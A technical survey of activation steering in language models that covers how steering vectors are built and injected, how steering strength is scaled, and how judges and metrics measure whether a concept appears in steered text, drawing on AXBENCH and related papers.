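# Evaluating activation steering and feature injection in language models

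## Steering vectors, learned features and how they are injected

Activation steering changes a language model's output by altering its internal activations without changing its weights. A researcher finds a vector that represents a chosen concept inside the model, then injects a multiple of that vector into the model's hidden states as it generates text. If the vector represents the concept well, the text takes on the concept. Some researchers want to use steering as an adjustable control over a model's output. Others use it to test claims about the model's internals. For example, if a certain direction represents cheerfulness, pushing the hidden states along it should make the text more cheerful. Both uses require checking whether the text changed as intended and what else changed with it.

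An example in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) shows some effects of injection that can be measured. Wu, Arora and colleagues asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model that Google released in 2024, to explain natural selection and its part in evolution, and injected the concept "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences" at several strengths. The weakest injection failed to bring out the concept, so its answer is the closest of their examples to one with no injection. The model compared natural selection to a playground where only the best child at some skill gets a treat, then began a numbered explanation with genetic variation. At five times that strength, the answer opened on a vibrant meadow at sunset, full of joyful birdsong, and contained little about evolution beyond a line about nature's artistry. At six times the weakest strength, the model wrote about picnics,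 laughter and gratitude in fairly smooth English, but no longer mentioned natural selection.

### Where the vector goes in

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it looks up an embedding, which is a vector with 2,304 entries in Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model in the same family as the one above. The vector at each position then passes through a series of layers (26 in Gemma-2-2B). Each layer computes an output from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds that output to the vector. This running sum is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is a hidden state, written h below. The model uses the hidden state at the last position after the final layer to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are the next-token distribution. The model draws one token from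 this distribution, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

A vector injected at layer 20 changes the input to all later layers, and so changes the probabilities of the next word. Using a single vector to represent a concept assumes that models encode concepts as directions in the space of hidden states, which is known as the "linear representation hypothesis".

### Obtaining a steering vector

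Most constructions start from texts that express the concept and texts that do not. For each of 500 concepts, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 72 responses that worked the concept in, and took 72 ordinary responses from the model they planned to steer. The hidden states of these texts at one layer form two clouds of points, with means μ₊ and μ₋. The simplest steering vector is the difference in means:

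v = μ₊ − μ₋

This subtraction requires labelled texts of both kinds but no training. Researchers on image generators used it as early as 2016. It became established in language models with activation addition, which Turner and colleagues published in August 2023. Their method subtracts the activations of one short prompt from those of another. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues released as a preprint in December 2023, averages such differences over many pairs of examples.

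A difference in means picks up everything that separates the two sets of texts. In the data just described, one model wrote the positive responses and another the negative ones, so part of the vector may well be a difference in writing style. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) measured how serious this problem can be in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*. For ten concepts, they sorted the training instructions into five topics and built two datasets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Their plain vector ran from the average of all the concepts' means to the mean of the target concept. On the skewed data, its cosine similarity to the topic direction reached 0.849, where 1 means that the two point the same way. The steered text's overall score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency on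 a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. Deleting the topic direction by hand raised the score to 0.583, which makes it fairly clear that the topic caused the drop.

Their own remedy does not need to know the topics. It projects the vector onto the leading eigenvectors of

Sₜ − r·S̄

where Sₜ is the scatter matrix of the target concept's hidden states around the common mean, S̄ is the average scatter matrix of the other concepts, and r is a weight. This keeps the directions in which the target stands out and drops those in which every concept varies. The projected vector was nearly at right angles to the topic (cosine 0.071) and scored 0.543 on the skewed data.

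The first principal component makes do with the positive texts alone. It is the direction along which their hidden states vary most:

v = the unit vector w that maximises Σᵢ (w · (hᵢ − μ₊))²

Only the choice of texts connects this formula to the concept. If those texts differ more in length or genre than in how strongly they express the concept, the component will capture length or genre instead. Its sign is also arbitrary, since w and −w fit equally well, so someone has to decide which direction represents more of the concept.

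A linear probe is a classifier that predicts from a hidden state whether the text expresses the concept. Training chooses w to minimise

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log σ(w · hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − σ(w · hᵢ))]

where yᵢ is 1 for a state from a positive text and 0 for one from a negative text, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The learned w then doubles as the steering vector. The probe needs the same labelled texts as the difference in means. But the direction that best separates two classes need not be one that the model makes use of when it writes. Wu and colleagues found the probe about as good as the difference in means at detecting concepts (0.940 against 0.942 on AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and clearly worse at steering.

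None of these methods takes any account of the text that comes out when the vector goes in. A vector trained by gradient descent does. Researchers add v to the hidden states while the frozen model processes a prompt x, and adjust v until responses that express the concept become more probable:

minimise −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; h → h + v)

Here yₜ is the t-th token of such a response. This is the usual fine-tuning objective, except that training learns a single vector instead of changing the weights. It needs prompts paired with responses that show the concept, and the plain version ignores the negative texts. The natural-selection answers above came from ReFT-r1, a hybrid introduced by Wu and colleagues. It trains one vector both to raise the probability of the positive responses and to detect the concept as a probe would. During training, the average of the highest detection values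 in a text sets the size of the injection. The data cost only about $0.008 per concept for 144 examples.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies vectors without anyone having picked a concept beforehand. It is a separate network, trained on hidden states from a large body of unlabelled text. For each state it computes a long list of activation values z, nearly all of them zero, and rebuilds the state as a weighted sum of learned directions:

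z = f(Wh + b),  h ≈ b′ + Σⱼ zⱼdⱼ

Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt state and the use of many directions at once. Each direction dⱼ, together with its value zⱼ, is a feature, and dⱼ serves as the steering vector. Wu and colleagues tested SAEs with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 or 131,000 features from GemmaScope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models.

The features in such a dictionary come without descriptions. A language model writes a feature label for each one after examining passages on which the feature is active, and users search these labels for the concept they want to steer towards. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of the labels in those tests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that such labels tend to focus on individual words and miss more abstract ideas. If a label is wrong, an injection that works will look like a failure, because evaluators will search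 the text for a concept that the feature never represented. If they have texts labelled for the concept, they can instead choose the feature whose values best separate positive from negative examples, though this gives up some of the advantage of needing no labelled data.

### Adding, clamping and replacing

The commonest injection is addition:

h → h + αv

The number α is the steering strength. The sum includes the original state, so later layers can still use what the model had computed about the prompt, at least while α is not too large.

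Clamping sets a feature to a chosen value c. The procedure is to break the hidden state down with the SAE, overwrite zⱼ with c, rebuild the state, and add back the part that the SAE had failed to reconstruct. All the other features cancel in this calculation, which leaves

h → h + (c − zⱼ)dⱼ

So clamping is the same as adding dⱼ with a strength that varies from token to token. If the feature is inactive on a token, clamping adds the full c·dⱼ. If its activation is already c, clamping changes nothing, and if its activation is higher, clamping lowers it to c. Setting c to zero removes the feature.

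Researchers at Anthropic have mostly used clamping, while Wu and colleagues used addition and then tested both methods on the same SAE features. Addition had the higher average overall score, 0.165 against 0.088, although the gap was much smaller on Gemma-2-9B than on the 2B model. A variant of clamping that could only raise a feature's value scored 0.090, so the fact that clamping sometimes lowers the value does not seem to explain the difference. All of these scores are low on a scale that ends at 2, and I would not conclude from them that clamping is worse in general.

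Replacement discards the original state altogether. The prompt contains a placeholder, some token such as a lone "X" whose own meaning is of no interest, and the vector takes over its embedding or its hidden state at a chosen layer:

h → αv, at the placeholder's position only

The rest of the prompt is unchanged, so it can contain a question about the placeholder. Because the old state is replaced entirely, α has to scale the vector to a length typical of states at that depth.

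Replacement acts at one position. Addition and clamping can too, but evaluations of steering usually apply them throughout the answer. Xenos and colleagues, for instance, add their vector to the hidden state of each token during generation. A vector injected at a single position affects later tokens only through attention, the part of each layer that carries information forward from earlier positions. At the same α, a 128-token answer therefore receives 128 injections if the vector is added at every token, but only one if it is added at a single position.

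### What a strength of 10 means

Scores depend heavily on steering strength (α), but strengths from different papers are not comparable because the effect of α depends on the length, or norm, of the hidden state. If a steering vector has length 1 and the hidden state has norm 100, an injection with α = 10 shifts the state by 10% of its length and, if the two are at right angles, turns it by about 6 degrees. At a layer where hidden states have norm 20, the same α shifts the state by 50% and turns it by about 27 degrees. The shift's relative size matters more than its absolute size because each layer in most current models rescales the state to a standard size before processing it.

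Norms differ a lot between layers and between model families, and for this reason Xenos and colleagues define strength as a fraction of the norm:

h → h + α‖h‖v

They try values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The 10% shift in the example corresponds to α = 0.1 on their scale, and at α = 1 the injected vector has the same length as the state it is added to.

Wu and colleagues instead tie strength to the concept. Their α is a steering factor multiplied by a maximum activation. For an SAE feature, that maximum is the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. For other vectors, it is the highest value in a set of evaluation texts. A factor of 1 is therefore roughly as strong as the concept gets in ordinary text. A factor of 0.2 gives α = 10 for a feature with a maximum of 50 and α = 40 for one with a maximum of 200. Converting a factor into a fraction of the norm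 requires both the maximum activation and the typical norm at that layer.

The effect of α also depends on the length of v. Wu and colleagues scale most of their vectors to length 1, but they exempt the plain gradient-trained vector, which they found hard to steer with under that constraint. If a difference in means keeps its natural length, α = 1 moves the state by the full difference between the two means. Some methods rotate the state instead of adding a vector, with a strength in degrees, and others blend it with a transformed copy, with a strength between 0 and 1.

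Tuned steering factors can differ widely between methods. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 steering methods and baselines, choosing the best factor for each from its customary range. On Gemma-2-2B, the best factor was 0.8 for the difference in means and 14 for RePS, a method that trains its intervention on preferences between responses. These factors alone do not show that RePS pushes the hidden states 17 times as hard.

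### Judges and baselines

Whether a text expresses "enjoyable experiences" depends on its meaning, which word counts measure poorly. Most of the evaluations here use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to score text against a written rubric. In Wu and colleagues' set-up, GPT-4o mini scores each answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. It gives each score in a separate call, after writing a short explanation. The meadow answer received 1 for concept, 1 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and the playground answer received 0, 2 and 1.

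The paper prints the same scores of 0, 2 and 1 under the picnic answer, which is full of the concept and never mentions natural selection. The judge may have scored it badly, but the identical numbers look more like a copying error. The judge, GPT-4o mini, also wrote the positive texts from which the vectors came, so it could be recognising its own version of each concept. Xenos and colleagues use a different judge, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, on most of their tasks.

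A judge's score needs a baseline for comparison. The obvious one is the unsteered model, which does not score zero. Xenos and colleagues report overall scores of 0.15 to 0.17 for three unsteered models on concepts from AXBENCH. Yang and colleagues add a control vector, which is the difference in means between two random groups of training examples. This vector represents no particular concept, so steering with it shows how an arbitrary push affects the text.

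The more demanding comparisons are with prompting and fine-tuning, the ordinary ways of getting a model to write about something. Xenos and colleagues add a fixed instruction to the prompt to work the concept into responses, whereas Wu and colleagues have another language model write a prompt for each concept. Fine-tuning trains the model on responses that express the concept, either updating all its weights or, as in the widely used LoRA method, training only small matrices that modify them. Fine-tuning has to be repeated for each new concept, while prompting takes almost no work and has proved a strong baseline.

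## How the text changes with the strength and place of an injection

An injection affects the text only by changing the next-token distribution, and the effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer. There the model takes the dot product of the hidden state h with an output vector uᵢ for each token i in its vocabulary. The result is the token's logit ℓᵢ, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

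ℓᵢ = uᵢ · h,  pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

Real models normalise h before this step, which the calculation ignores for the moment. Replacing h with h + αv gives

ℓᵢ → ℓᵢ + α(v · uᵢ)

Each token's logit rises in proportion to the steering strength and to how far its output vector points the same way as the steering vector v. Suppose a token has a probability of 1%, and the injection raises its logit by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. Its odds against all the other tokens start at 1 to 99. The injection multiplies those odds by e³, or about 20, so they become roughly 20 to 99, a probability of about 17%.

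| Rise in the logit | Token that starts at 1% | Token that starts at 0.001% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.3% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.02% |
| 6 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 9 | 99% | 7.5% |

Doubling the strength raises the first token's probability from 17% to 80%, turning an occasional word into the most likely one. The second token remains very unlikely at the same strengths. A word that already suits the prompt therefore needs a much weaker injection than one that doesn't.

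The effect also depends on how the model picks its tokens. Xenos and colleagues use greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most probable token. Under this method, raising a token's probability from 1% to 17% doesn't change the text as long as another token is more probable. When the model samples instead, small changes in probability add up over the length of an answer. If a group of concept words has a combined probability of 0.1% at every step, at least one of them will appear in about 12% of 128-token answers. Raising their logits by 3 increases that to about 92%. With either method, the first changed word becomes part of the context for the rest of the answer.

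At very high strengths, the term α(v · uᵢ) outweighs the prompt's contribution to the logits. The same few tokens then have the highest logits at every step, which is one cause of repetition. Normalisation stops the logits from growing without limit, but the rescaled state still moves closer to the direction of v, and the prompt's influence fades.

At earlier layers this simple relation breaks down. For a small α, the change in a logit is approximately

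Δℓᵢ ≈ α(v · gᵢ)

where gᵢ is the gradient of the logit with respect to the hidden state at the layer of injection. At the last layer gᵢ is just uᵢ, whatever the prompt. Further down it varies with the prompt and the position, because the remaining layers rescale the altered state, transform it and mix it with information from other tokens. They may amplify the injected vector or largely cancel it. For a large α even the approximation fails, since those layers are not linear.

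### From no visible change to broken text

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, tracked how answers change as steering strength increases. They built steering vectors for 100 of the AXBENCH concepts and injected them into Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat, small models from 2024 and 2023. An LLM judge, whose labels largely matched a human annotator's, classified each answer as "normal" (responds to the question without the concept), "concept-related" (contains the concept) or "corrupted" (nonsense, heavy repetition or broken symbols). As strength increased, the share of concept-related answers rose to a peak and then fell, while the share of corrupted answers rose and then levelled off.

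These labels don't show whether an answer addresses the question. The judge only had to find the concept in the text, so an answer that ignores the question can still count as a success, and the fluent reply about picnics in the natural-selection example would be labeled "concept-related". Separate ratings for concept and relevance show that there is often a range of strengths, between those that give useful answers and those that give broken ones, at which the model writes fluently but doesn't answer the question.

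Xenos and colleagues give an example that shows three of the four stages on one prompt, each produced by a different method. They asked Qwen3-8B (2025) to calculate a total profit from four quarterly percentages, and steered it towards "references to accountability and consequences for actions". They ran each method at its best-scoring settings.

- With a difference in means, the answer discussed how to interpret the percentages, much as the unsteered model did, and accountability never came up. The judge gave it 0 for concept, 2 for relevance and 2 for fluency.
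- With the projected vector, the model kept to the profit question but wrote about "the accountability of each quarter's actions". The scores were 1, 2 and 2.
- With Linear-AcT, a method that passes the hidden states through a fitted linear map, the model abandoned the arithmetic for a smooth paragraph on personal choices and societal structures. The scores were 1, 0 and 2.

The difference-in-means vector was injected at 0.9 of the hidden state's norm, and the projected vector at only 0.5. So a strong injection in a poor direction can leave the concept out of the text entirely, and strength alone does not determine which stage an answer reaches.

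The fourth stage can also appear later in a conversation, at a strength that seemed safe at the start. Xenos and colleagues ran 30 conversations of 20 turns for each method on Qwen3-8B, choosing the strength based on the first turn. The model kept its stored computations from earlier turns, so each new reply drew on states that the injection had already altered. The table compares the average of the first three turns with the average of the last three.

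| Method | Replies with the concept | Replies at least somewhat fluent | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 51% → 50% | 65% → 13% | 36% → 10% |
| Projected vector | 95% → 98% | 98% → 83% | 93% → 80% |
| System prompt | 91% → 71% | 100% → 100% | 91% → 71% |

Text steered with the difference in means fell into repetition loops, although the concept was about as common at the end as at the beginning. With a system prompt, the text stayed fluent but the concept faded. An evaluation that scores one short answer per prompt would miss both trends.

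### Layer and token position

Wu and colleagues tested 14 steering factors at two layers each of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and scored the text separately for the concept and for relevance to the instruction. As the factor grew, the instruction score fell steadily for every method. The concept score rose and then fell at the earlier layers (10 in the smaller model and 20 in the larger), but mostly kept rising at the later ones (20 and 31). ReFT-r1, their jointly trained vector, had the highest concept score at any given instruction score.

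The last-layer calculation suggests a reason for the difference, though Wu and colleagues did not test it. A vector injected late passes through few layers, so it acts more like a direct bonus for the concept's vocabulary, and a stronger injection produces more of those words. An early injection passes through many layers that have never processed such a state, and once their output breaks down, the concept can disappear along with everything else.

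A concept score can keep rising even as the text becomes incoherent. AXBENCH's judge rates the concept without regard to grammar or coherence, so a jumble of concept words can still score well. Gao and colleagues use mutually exclusive labels, so an answer that their judge calls corrupted cannot also count towards the concept. They saw concept-related answers peak and then decline at both of the layers they tried in each model. The two sets of curves may therefore differ partly because of the scoring. Wu and colleagues found that the earlier layers did better on the overall score, which also counts relevance and fluency. The difference in means scored 0.297 at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and 0.178 at layer 20. In Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.322 at layer 20 and 0.158 at layer 31. ReFT-r1 and the SAE features also scored higher at the earlier layer of each model.

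Which tokens receive the injection matters at least as much as which layer does. Gao and colleagues looked for the smallest multiple of a difference-in-means vector at which most answers began to break.

| Tokens that receive the vector | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Every prompt token | 5 | 5 |
| Last prompt token only | 50 | 80 |
| Every output token | 50 | 80 |
| Every token | 3 | 3 |

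These limits are round numbers chosen by inspection, but the gaps between them are too large to come from rounding. The number of injections is a poor guide to the limit. Answers could run to 32 tokens, yet injecting at every output token had the same limit as a single injection at the end of the prompt. Injecting throughout the prompt cut the limit by a factor of ten or more. This is probably because the model uses the prompt at every step of its answer, and if all of the prompt's states have shifted, no intact copy of the question remains.

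### Why the same injection works on one prompt and fails on another

Even when the vector, strength, layer and tokens are fixed, the concept appears on some prompts and not on others. The first table accounts for some of this variation, because prompts differ in how probable the concept's words were before the injection. Gao and colleagues propose a geometric explanation, the Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis.

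They start from a weakness in the strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that unrelated concepts lie at right angles to each other, so pushing along one leaves the others unchanged. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d directions at right angles to each other. A model that represents more than d concepts must therefore let some of them overlap, and an injection along one of those will also move others.

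For a given prompt, let r be the state behind the original answer and r꜀ the state behind a fluent answer that expresses the concept. The ideal injection is the difference between them, which Gao and colleagues treat as a sum of contributions from many concepts:

v_d = r꜀ − r = Σᵢ αᵢaᵢ

Here aᵢ is the direction of concept i and αᵢ is the size of its contribution. Each contribution has a part along v_d and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular parts must cancel out because the total points exactly along v_d.

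A steering vector comes from other prompts and will not match v_d exactly. It splits into

v = v_axis + v_side + ε

where v_axis lies along v_d, v_side is the part that matters at right angles to it, and ε is a remainder that the hypothesis treats as unimportant. The first part moves the text towards a fluent answer with the concept. The effect of v_side depends on which way it points. If it adds more of the target concept than of all the others combined, the concept appears sooner. If the other concepts dominate, they delay or suppress it. Gao and colleagues summarise the sideways directions in a plane around the axis, which gives the cylinder its name, and they call the favourable parts of that plane "sensitive sectors".

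Once v_d is known, the length of the sideways part is easy to compute, but the sector is not, because different mixtures of concepts can add up to the same v_d. The same sideways push may favour the target in one mixture and a competitor in another. If this is right, an evaluator can estimate how well a vector works on average but cannot tell from v and v_d alone whether it will work on a particular prompt.

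For each prompt, they defined v_d as the change in the hidden state when an instruction to include the concept was added. To test the role of the sideways part of the steering vector, they shrank it in 25 steps and tried a range of injection strengths at each step. When they kept more of the sideways part, the concept appeared at lower strengths, but the text also broke down at lower strengths. The output was most stable when they removed the sideways part entirely. However, shrinking one part of a vector also shortens the whole vector, so a weaker injection would explain some of this effect without any cylinder.

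They also checked whether prompts with similar difference vectors respond alike. For pairs of prompts with the same target concept, they compared the cosine similarity of the two difference vectors with the gap between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation on Gemma-2B-IT was −0.034, indistinguishable from zero. This fits the claim that the sector can't be determined from v_d, but noise in the estimates of v_d or of the strength at which the concept first appears would give much the same result.

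More direct evidence for the cylinder comes from vectors optimised for one prompt at a time, under 20 different limits on length. The first three principal components of these vectors accounted for about 95% of their variance. This is partly expected, because every optimisation began from a multiple of the same difference vector. A comparison with random directions is more informative. Moving along the axis changed the training loss by 6.05, compared with 1.59 for a random axis, and turning within the plane changed it by 0.51, compared with 0.07 for a random plane. So the sideways direction matters, but on this measure far less than the distance along the axis.

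One of their formulas fits the rest of the account badly. It makes the gain in concept expression per unit of vector length proportional to

sinᵐθ · cosⁿθ

where θ is the angle between v and v_d, and m and n are positive constants. At θ = 0 this is zero, so a perfectly aligned vector would have no effect at all, although elsewhere they state that the axis alone is enough in the ideal case. They report the same patterns in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework that nobody can verify directly. The overlap between concepts is on firmer ground than the particular shape they give it.

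### What else the vector carries

Overlap is also a problem for feature steering. In an October 2024 study of features related to social biases, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic found a moderate range of strengths that shifted the model's answers without much harm to its other abilities. Beyond that range, those abilities declined. They also found off-target effects, in which steering a feature associated with one kind of bias changed another. Wu and colleagues cite the study as earlier evidence that stronger steering harms capabilities.

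In the planted-topic experiment from the previous section, Xenos and colleagues knew what the unwanted content was because they had added it themselves. The skewed training data nearly halved the plain vector's overall score, while the projected vector kept 88% of its score.

More strength could not repair the damage because the plain vector pointed mostly along the topic direction. Its cosine similarity to that direction was 0.849, so an injection of length 1 moved the state 0.849 along the topic and at most 0.53 in any direction at right angles to it. Even if the concept accounted for all of that remainder, delivering one unit of it would take a strength of about 1.9, which would also add 1.6 units of topic. An evaluator who saw only a weak concept score might increase the strength and push the answer further off the prompt.

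Ordinary training data seem to cause a milder version of the same problem. Without any planted topic, projection raised the overall score of a standard difference in means by 0.28 to 0.36 on the three models that Xenos and colleagues tested. Projection requires examples of other concepts to identify which directions are shared. Adding five to ten of them gave most of the benefit, and the average score peaked at 20 and was lower at 50.

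The product v · uᵢ from the last-layer formula can be used to look for such contents with little compute. Xenos and colleagues passed their vectors through the model's final normalisation and output vectors, as if they were hidden states, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. For a concept about dates in programming in Qwen3-8B, the projected vector's top tokens were fragments of date-handling code, such as "=datetime" and ".strftime", while the difference in means gave "negotiations", "conditions" and "interests". For the emotion of surprise in Gemma-2-9B, the projected vector gave "suddenly", "shocking" and "unexpectedly", and the difference in means gave "wow", "trembling" and "prelude".

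These vectors belong to layer 21, well before the end of either model, so the lists don't reflect the effect of the remaining layers. Xenos and colleagues therefore treat the lists as an aid to interpretation, not a measurement of how token probabilities change. A list of unrelated words is a reason to suspect the vector, but a sensible list does not guarantee that the steered text will express the concept.

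## Measuring whether the concept appears in the text

The claim that steering brought out a concept can mean four things: a certain word occurs in the text, the text mentions the concept, the text is about the concept, or the text has the concept as a quality, such as a cheerful tone or a formal style. A single answer can meet some of these criteria and not others. In the profit example from the previous section, one answer steered towards accountability contained the phrase "the accountability of each quarter's actions". The word occurs, but the phrase barely counts as a mention of the concept, because a quarter can't be held accountable. The answer is still about a profit calculation, and one odd phrase doesn't give the whole answer a tone or style.

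The meadow answer, steered towards enjoyable experiences, is nearly the reverse: its tone is positive, but it describes a meadow rather than enjoyment. A search for words from the concept's description could easily miss the concept here. Both answers scored 1 out of 2 for the concept, so the score alone doesn't show in which sense it was present.

### Word counts, classifiers and embeddings

Counting words is the easiest measure. To test a vector for weddings, Turner and colleagues counted nine words in the steered text, including "marry", "bride" and "honeymoon". The list also includes "groom", so a passage about brushing a horse could count towards weddings. A wedding scene with vows and a tiered cake might score zero if it uses none of the nine words. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that many abstract behaviours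 have no such vocabulary, and that a badly chosen list makes comparisons between behaviours unfair.

Word frequencies can still separate texts well. Wu and colleagues trained a classifier on word counts alone to recognise texts containing each AXBENCH concept. It reached an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.942 for the difference in means. They attribute this to statistical biases in text written by language models, so the classifier may have partly learned which words GPT-4o mini tends to use, rather than the concept.

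Trained classifiers are better suited to measuring qualities such as sentiment. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, towards a topic, a sentiment, toxicity or simpler language. They measured sentiment with both a word lexicon and a trained classifier, and the two gave similar results at each steering strength on Llama 3 8B.

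Their readability measures were less dependable on damaged text. In the 3B model of the same family, the measures gave conflicting complexity scores once steering had degraded the text. In the 1B model, the average complexity of news summaries fell from 6.00 to 4.94 at a strength of 1, as intended, but rose to 5.40 at a strength of 2, with twice the spread. A classifier trained on ordinary prose can give almost any score to text that no longer resembles it. Classifiers for related qualities also overlap. Steering the 32B Qwen 3 model towards toxicity made its summaries more negative in sentiment, although steering sentiment had little effect on toxicity.

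Another approach compares embeddings. An embedding model represents a text as a vector, and texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The concept score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the concept's name and that of the steered text. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) used this measure for 60 everyday concepts, such as carrot, kidney and golf, in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*.

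| Text | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|
| A sentence on London's financial district and population | −0.001 |
| A story opening about a young rabbit dreaming of the sun | 0.224 |
| Two sentences on the carrot as a root and a source of vitamin A | 0.542 |
| "Carrots are carrot", over and over | 0.600 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 0.699 |

The text about the rabbit gets some credit even though it never mentions carrots. The only text that gives information about carrots scores below a repetition loop and a nonsensical question, because the measure depends on how much of the text's meaning the concept takes up. Adding anything else, even useful detail, tends to lower the score.

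Average similarity ranked 48 combinations of model and method in almost the same order as the average rating from an LLM judge (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 is perfect). Similarity is less reliable for sorting individual texts. Those that the judge rated 0, 1 and 2 had average similarities of 0.07, 0.20 and 0.39, with standard deviations of 0.08, 0.13 and 0.15, so a text with a similarity of 0.3 is within one standard deviation of the average for both 1 and 2. The high correlation also doesn't show that either measure treats repetition properly, since the judge had instructions to disregard grammar. Nearly all the concepts were things or subjects, so the correlation is little evidence about tone or style, where a formal letter, for example, may not have a high similarity to the word "formality".

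### The AXBENCH concept rubric

An LLM judge can, in principle, assess any concept that someone can describe. For the concept score in AXBENCH, the judge receives only the concept's description and the steered text. Its instructions are to consider whether the text clearly incorporates the concept, "without regard for grammar or logical coherence", and to point out references to the concept before choosing a rating:

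- 0 if the concept is not present at all
- 1 if it is somewhat present, "but minimally or awkwardly incorporated"
- 2 if the text incorporates it more fully, with stronger and more natural integration

Wu and colleagues left the model's instruction out of the prompt for judging the concept because, when they put the instruction, the concept and the response in one prompt, the judge usually overlooked a missing concept as long as the response followed the instruction. An ordinary unsteered answer could then get a good rating. With separate prompts, a helpful answer can't make up for a missing concept.

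Because of this separation, the judge cannot detect when the unsteered model would have written about the target concept anyway, as when the instruction asks for a wedding speech and the concept is weddings.

The wording is also awkward in places. The judge is supposed to ignore grammar and coherence, but the difference between a rating of 1 and a rating of 2 depends partly on whether the concept fits in naturally, so a jumble of concept words could earn either. Asking for references to the concept also works better for subjects than for qualities. A story can be sad throughout without mentioning sadness, and a judge looking for references may rate it too low.

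### Multiple choice and free text

Early studies of steering often avoided judging text by asking multiple-choice questions. Rimsky and colleagues tested contrastive activation addition on the 2023 Llama 2 chat models in two ways. They gave the models questions with two possible answers, only one of which showed the target behaviour, and compared the average probability of that answer with and without steering. They also asked the models open-ended questions and had a language model rate how strongly the answers showed the behaviour.

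Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, replaced the probability with a difference between logits:

m = ℓ(y₊) − ℓ(y₋)

Here y₊ is the answer that matches the behaviour and y₋ is the one that does not. Each is usually a single letter or a "Yes" or "No". If these are the only two options, the probability of the matching answer is 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ). If steering moves m from −4 to −2, this probability rises from about 2% to 12%. That is a clear effect on either measure, but the other answer is still more likely.

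The multiple-choice measure is exact, quick and needs no judge, but it tests a much easier task than writing free text. The prompt already spells out the behaviour, so the vector only has to make the model favour one of two tokens. In free text, the model has to produce the behaviour itself, and each token depends on those before it. If an answer opens with a stock disclaimer, for example, that may determine the rest of the answer. The vector also comes from hidden states at the position of the answer letter, where the model is processing a choice between options, so it may not have the same effect in the middle of a paragraph.

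Pres and colleagues found such a failure when they steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes from its developers. They told the model that they wanted it to speak more formally and asked whether it authorised the change. The steered model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" over "No, I don't authorize this change" when given those two options. Without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorisation. This single example doesn't show how often the two formats disagree.

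Free text can also hide a partial success. In another test, they steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and had it complete a sentence in which a "farsighted individual" chooses between a new car now and a better one in a year. The model wrote that it would prefer "the latter option", so the steering seemed to have failed. But "immediate" was as likely as "latter" at that point, with a probability of 0.39 each, and "shorter" and "short" had another 0.16 between them. The model could easily have chosen the car now in a second sample. Without steering, the most likely words were "option", "latter" and "wait".

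Pres and colleagues concluded from examples like these that an evaluation of behaviour steering should use open-ended contexts, account for how probable the model finds the text, allow comparisons across behaviours, and include a baseline. Their proposed test pairs each open-ended prompt with two continuations, one that shows the behaviour and one that shows the opposite. They measure the likelihood of both continuations under the steered and unsteered models, then average the changes over the cases where the unsteered model's preference for the behaviour is weakest, so that examples it already handles as desired don't inflate the result.

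This test separates promoting a behaviour from suppressing its opposite. On the quarter of continuations where the unsteered model did worst, the corrigibility vector made the non-corrigible ones less likely (by 0.04 on a rescaled log-likelihood), but it also made the corrigible ones slightly less likely (by 0.01). ITI, an intervention for truthfulness, made truthful continuations more likely and untruthful ones less likely, by 0.08 each. Pres and colleagues acknowledge a limitation of the test: the steered model only assigns likelihoods to continuations written by GPT-4, which may be unlike anything Llama 2 would produce.

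Most later studies have had the steered model write free text. AXBENCH was partly a response to this criticism, and Braun and colleagues tested summarisation because so much earlier work had used multiple choice. They found that steering could control the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries across all their datasets. In the 1B Llama model, a steering strength of 2 raised the average sentiment of news summaries from −0.08 to 0.79. But their vectors came from 100 pairs of contrasting texts, so the result doesn't settle whether vectors built from the answer letters of multiple-choice questions also work in free text.

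### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average can also mislead when the format is right. Tan and colleagues studied 40 datasets of questions about behaviours and personality traits, most of them with 1,000 questions written by a language model. They steered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, fitted a line to the logit difference m against strength, and called its slope "steerability". In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the individual questions, meaning that the vector pushed the model away from the behaviour.

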